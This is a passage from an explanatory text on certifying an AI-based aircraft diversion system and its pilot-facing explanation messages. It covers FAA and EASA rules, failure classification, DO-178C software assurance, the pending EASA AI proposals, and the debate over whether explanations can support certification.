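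If the team ran its trial with 80 line pilots before speaking to the authority, the results would normally count as development work, which a company may share for information only. The team could still use them to argue that a smaller test, agreed with the authority, is enough. The full-simulator trial with five crews would be a good candidate for certification credit if the message and display matched the final design and the authority had approved the scenarios beforehand.

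Both authorities expect more thorough evidence for designs that are novel, complex or closely tied to other systems. They judge novelty by whether the technology works in a new way, requires new procedures, changes how the crew interacts with the aircraft, or changes the crew's tasks. The diversion system probably does all of these. The pilot used to choose the airport, but now she reviews a choice the aircraft has already begun to carry out. A simple message on a familiar display might need only a short evaluation, but this one arrives with an automatic turn and depends on the runway database, engine monitoring and weather feed.

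The manufacturer may assume that crews have been trained on the equipment, but it can't use training to excuse a bad design. EASA says some designs known to cause errors were approved in the past because training or procedures were expected to deal with the errors, and this was often a mistake.

The rule is also limited to equipment that crew members use from their normal seats on the flight deck. The supervisor of three aircraft sits at a desk on the ground, so the rule doesn't apply to the same message on the supervisor's screen. An authority could impose similar requirements on a ground station, but a message that passed in the cockpit wouldn't automatically meet them.

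Smaller aircraft come under a different rule. Syfert's *14 C.F.R. § 23.2605* reproduces the US version, which is much shorter than 25.1302 and would apply to a Cessna Caravan like the one Merlin flies. It requires timely information about unsafe conditions, clear enough to avoid likely crew errors.

### When the explanation is what fails

A safety engineer has to treat the message as equipment that can fail, as well as an aid to the pilot. For warnings, the relevant rule, 25.1309, requires that the crew learn of unsafe operating conditions in a way that lets them act, and that the design minimise crew errors that could create further hazards (reproduced in U.S. Department of Transportation, 2013).

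Engineers list the ways a function can fail and classify each failure condition by its effects. A minor failure slightly increases the crew's work or slightly reduces safety margins, and a major failure does so significantly. A hazardous failure greatly reduces safety margins, leaves the crew so overloaded that it can't be relied on, or seriously injures or kills a few people. A catastrophic failure usually destroys the aircraft and kills many of those on board. Each class has a limit on how often the failure may happen and a development assurance level, from D for minor up to A for catastrophic.

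The classes in this table are a plausible first attempt for the failing engine. A real manufacturer would have to agree on them with the authority.

| Fault in the message | Likely result | Class | Limit per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't appear | The pilot looks up the runway data on another page | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| It gives a convincing reason to fly past a runway that is long enough | Six extra minutes on a failing engine | Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
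| It shows the nearer runway as 2,600 metres long when it is 1,600 | The pilot rejects a sound diversion and runs off the end of the runway | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |

A function normally takes the level of its worst failure, so the message needs level B. If the nearer runway ended at a cliff, or the aircraft carried passengers, the overrun could be catastrophic and the level would rise to A. A team that thought of the message as just helpful text may not expect this. A missing explanation can be much safer than a wrong one, so software that can't establish its reason should display "Reason unavailable" instead of a guess.

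The limits per flight hour apply to random failures, such as a memory chip corrupting a digit. A software design error, by contrast, is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, and nobody can calculate its rate in advance. Aviation standards therefore require more rigorous development where the effects of an error would be worse, and the level specifies how rigorous it must be.

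The authorities' guidance on 25.1309 has long treated numerical estimates of crew error as infeasible, so the trial results don't fit neatly into this calculation. In the final trial, one of 40 pilots with the message accepted the bad diversion, but the guidance doesn't support using that 2.5% as the chance that the pilot misses an error and multiplying it by the chance that the software makes one. Assessors ask instead whether crews can realistically be expected to do the task correctly. If so, the manufacturer gets full credit for it, and if not, it gets none.

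In the trial, pilots reliably called the controller, an ordinary task, when the message read "Length unconfirmed, ask controller". Without the message, about half the pilots failed to notice that a plausible runway length was out of date. An assessor could reasonably give credit for calling the controller when prompted, but not for noticing an outdated length unprompted.

### Why the explanation isn't an independent check

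Level B development is expensive, but engineers can sometimes do less of it under ARP4754B, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems. If two functions would both have to fail to cause a hazardous condition, engineers can sometimes develop each to level C, or one to B and the other to D. The functions must be independent, so that one mistake can't defeat both.

A company would not be justified in arguing that its diversion software needs only level C because the explanation would expose any bad decision. In the case of the outdated runway length, the software and the message used the same figure from the same database, so the error that caused the bad decision also produced a convincing reason for it.

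A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the chance that a diversion is unsound and $\beta$ the share of unsound diversions caused by something that the decision and the explanation both use. For these, assume that the explanation repeats the error. For the rest, let $q$ be the chance that the explanation fails to reveal it. The chance of an unsound diversion that the explanation doesn't reveal is then

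$$P=p\,[\beta+(1-\beta)\,q]$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that one diversion in 1,000 is unsound and that the explanation hides one in 100 of the errors it doesn't share. If it shared none, the chance of an unsound diversion with a hidden error would be one in 100,000. If 30% of the errors came from a source shared with the explanation, and it hid all of those, the chance would be about one in 3,300, some 30 times higher. Perfecting the explanation for the other errors would hardly help, because the shared ones would still leave a chance of three in 10,000.

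A decision and its explanation relying on the same model is as bad as both relying on the same database. If a camera system mistakes fresh tarmac for a wet surface, both will be based on that mistake. A second model may repeat the first one's error, as Yuan and colleagues' language models did.

An explanation program that worked out its own reasons from its own data would be more independent of the flight software, but it would no longer report why that software turned the aircraft. A faithful explanation has to use the same facts as the decision, including any that are wrong, so a team that needs both an explanation and an independent check should probably build two functions.

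A separate runway-overrun warning with its own data could check the runway length, or the pilot could call the controller. The revised message shows the pilot when to make that call but doesn't check the length itself. If the manufacturer wants credit for catching an outdated length, it should claim it for the call and test whether crews make the call.

EASA applies the same principle to AI tools that aviation companies use on the ground. A tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need approval if people rely on that output in safety work without such a check. This suggests that engineers could have a language model draft the wording of the messages months before the first flight, check every sentence themselves, and install only the finished text.

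### What DO-178C asks of the software

Manufacturers normally follow the DO-178C standard to show that airborne software is fit for use. The standard sets 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Most concern requirements and the evidence that the software meets them.

The diversion message might start from the requirement "When the nearer runway is too short, the message shall give the length needed and the length available." Engineers break this into more detailed requirements, such as rounding the length needed up to the next 100 feet and the length available down. They must trace every piece of code to a requirement, and every requirement to code and a test. An engineer who finds a line of code that changes the stated length for certain airports can ask which requirement it serves.

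The tests come from the requirements as well. For the rounding rule, they would include lengths just above and below a multiple of 100 feet. Engineers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. If no test reached a piece of code, that suggests a test or requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

The level determines how thorough the coverage must be. Suppose the software displays a warning if it has received no runway notices that day or if its database has expired. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires the tests to produce both outcomes of the decision, warning and no warning, which takes two tests. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: one with neither problem, one with only the notices missing, and one with only the database expired.

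This process works well for a message built from fixed wording and logged figures, but badly for a learned explainer, such as a neural network that picks the reason or a language model that writes the sentence. The network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and it performs the same operations for every input. A single test might run nearly every statement, so engineers could report full coverage after one diversion and know almost nothing about how the explainer would handle the next. The difference between a good explainer and a bad one is in the numerical weights, which code coverage doesn't measure.

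Traceability has the same difficulty. "The message shall give the reason that determined the choice" is a good requirement, but nobody can trace it to an individual weight in the model or say what that weight is for. EASA accepts that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down in the usual way. A language model may also produce a new sentence each time, so a tester can't write down the correct one in advance.

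EASA adds steps for the learned part. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes these as a W-shaped process, which extends the usual V-shaped sequence of specifying, building and checking with separate phases for training the model and verifying it. The applicant has to show that the model will perform acceptably on cases it wasn't trained on and stay stable across the whole range of conditions it is meant for, including rare combinations of them.

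According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the range of conditions a system is designed to operate in contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing that range into small blocks to check the data and the model's stability in each. A diversion system with six factors, such as distance, wind and weight, and ten intervals for each would have a million blocks. With ten factors it would have ten billion, and simulating one diversion in each block, at one per second, would take over 300 years.

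G-34/WG-114, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, has also been drafting an industry standard for this, ARP6983/ED-324. The drafts concentrate on models that finish learning before they enter service, and set out how to specify and check the training data and the model before engineers turn the model into ordinary software. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller from late 2025, shows the committee among EASA's partners in developing guidance. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work doesn't mention the standard, and an applicant shouldn't plan on using it until its own authority has agreed to accept it.

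For a level B message, the practical choice for now is to produce the explanation without the learned part. If the diversion software can log the runway length it checked and the length it required, conventional code can put both into a sentence.

### Binding, proposed and exploratory texts

Teams can easily mistake a proposal for a rule, especially when both come from the same agency and use the same vocabulary. This was the position in early October 2026:

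| Text | Status | What it means for the diversion message |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1302 and 25.1309 | Binding in the US | A large aircraft with the message on its flight deck must comply |
| CS 25.1302 and 25.1309 | Binding on a project once they are part of the rules EASA sets for that aircraft | The same |
| The FAA's circular and EASA's accepted means of compliance | Not binding | An accepted way to comply, though a company can propose another |
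| EASA's notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | Likely future requirements for AI at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned | Would apply the general requirements to aircraft and other fields |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, which can become binding on one project | Source of the explainability objectives |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Exploratory | First treatment of remote or absent supervisors |
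| The FAA's AI roadmap | Exploratory | General principles, with no test for an explanation |

The European Union's AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly, through aviation rules that must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA's first step towards such rules is NPA 2025-07, a proposal it published on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that learn from data.

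Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it will at first restrict how critical an AI system may be. A learned explainer that needs level B may therefore not qualify. EASA also won't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service, and updates have to go through a controlled process on the ground. This would rule out a controller like the one in the simulated Citation, which kept learning as it flew.

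In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had not yet issued the second proposal either, although Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* had given 2026 as its date. Under its terms of reference for the work, EASA intends to amend all related certification specifications, so the wording of CS-25 may change.

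The aircraft in the running example doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. With a pilot on board who can stop the turn, it is a Level 2A system, which the proposal covers if the software learned from data. If engineers wrote the diversion rules by hand, the proposal doesn't cover them, though DO-178C works well for such rules. If the supervisor is on the ground with three aircraft, the system becomes Level 3A, which only proposed Issue 3 addresses. EASA has finished taking comments on that paper and calls it a "vector of exploration", so a company can use it to prepare questions for the agency but can't show compliance with it.

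Guidance can still have legal force before the general rules are in place. When a design is too unusual for the existing specifications, an authority can write special conditions that bind only that project. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) says the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through such conditions. The explainability objectives could therefore be a condition of approval for one applicant's aircraft while remaining optional for its competitors.

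The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, sets out principles such as working within the existing certification system, introducing AI step by step and relying on industry standards. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in use. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person. This is good advice for anyone writing cockpit messages, because "I decided to divert" suggests a colleague who could answer questions and take responsibility. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026, still calls the guidance from both agencies initial.

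For a US project, the firm requirements remain 25.1302, 25.1309 and their equivalents for smaller aircraft. A company that meets them with good pilot trials will have shown that crews can use the message, but it still has to persuade the FAA that the software behind it makes safe decisions.

### Should explanations help to certify the AI?

Engineers disagree about whether explanations can help with that second task. The disagreement is usually about the detailed explanations that engineers and regulators examine, not the line of text on the pilot's display.

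Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that explanations should count toward certification. They compare explanation to a structural inspection, since it can show whether a model relied on features that make physical sense, while a test score shows how well the model did on past cases. They want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", but they would keep the tests and add explanations to them.

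Their framework has three parts, illustrated here with the diversion software. Engineers would first check the software's reasons against physics. The runway length it requires should increase when the aircraft is heavier or the runway is wet, and an explanation that shows the opposite reveals a fault, even if the software has chosen the right airport in every test so far. Next, they would make conditions more extreme and watch for strange reasons, which may appear before strange decisions. Finally, they would treat unstable reasons as a sign of uncertainty. If the main reason changes from runway length to crosswind because the wind rose by one knot, the software may be outside the conditions it learned from. The records would give regulators an audit trail.

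Vinuesa and colleagues make an argument about what certification could become, but they don't report a system that an authority approved on this basis. They acknowledge the main danger, that a plausible explanation can create a false sense of understanding, and they want engineers to test explanations for faithfulness and stability before relying on them. They also point out that a faithful explanation is useless to a regulator who can't relate it to anything they know.

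The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants AI certified to the same standards as everything else on the aircraft, and it wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. On that view, an aircraft shouldn't be allowed to divert by itself, however well it explains its decision.

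The opposing view is that certification should rest on evidence of what the system does and on limits that hold whatever its reasons are. The X-62A test jet, for example, has a safety system that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the jet and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the AI programs "completely unproven robots", yet the school rated all the flights as low risk. Nobody had to understand why the software rolled left, because the limits would have contained a bad roll.

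Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour, is another way to do without explanations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. For the cargo aircraft, a comparable property would be that the software never chooses a runway shorter than the length it has calculated. A proof would cover every input within its stated range, which no test campaign or collection of explanations could do.

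Neither method transfers easily to the diversion. The X-62A's limits protect the aircraft from manoeuvres that would be dangerous within seconds. A flight to the wrong airport can stay within every speed, height and load limit until it lands. Engineers could add a check that rejects short runways, but they would have to think of each such check, and this one wouldn't catch a preference for maintenance bases. A proof has the same weakness, since it covers only the properties that engineers thought to specify, and it also relies on correct runway data. The low-risk rating also applied to test flights with a safety pilot on board, which is far from approval for service without one.

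An explanation can help engineers find faults such as the maintenance-base one. If most large airports have both a long runway and a company base, thousands of simulated diversions might look sensible despite the fault. If an attribution gave heavy weight to the base, engineers would know which cases to run next. They would then show the authority the aircraft's behaviour in those cases as evidence, rather than the explanation.

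Explanations are more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. A confirmed bad reason is enough to stop the project, but a good reason shows only that one influence on the decision was sensible, and testers may have missed another. It therefore seems right to give credit for using explanations to choose tests, but to be much more reluctant to accept fewer tests because the explanations look good.

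The two sides value a test pilot's approval differently. For supporters of explanation, she is one of the experts who can compare the software's reasons with good airmanship. She might notice that it treats a wet runway and an icy one alike, which an engineer could miss. Her judgement is useful only if engineers have already confirmed that the software acted on the reasons it gave. For those who rely on behaviour and limits, her opinion of the reasons adds nothing to the case for the AI, but her flights still show whether a crew can stop the turn in time. Both sides can use her results under 25.1302, but on either view she could not sign for the diversion software just because its messages made sense to her.
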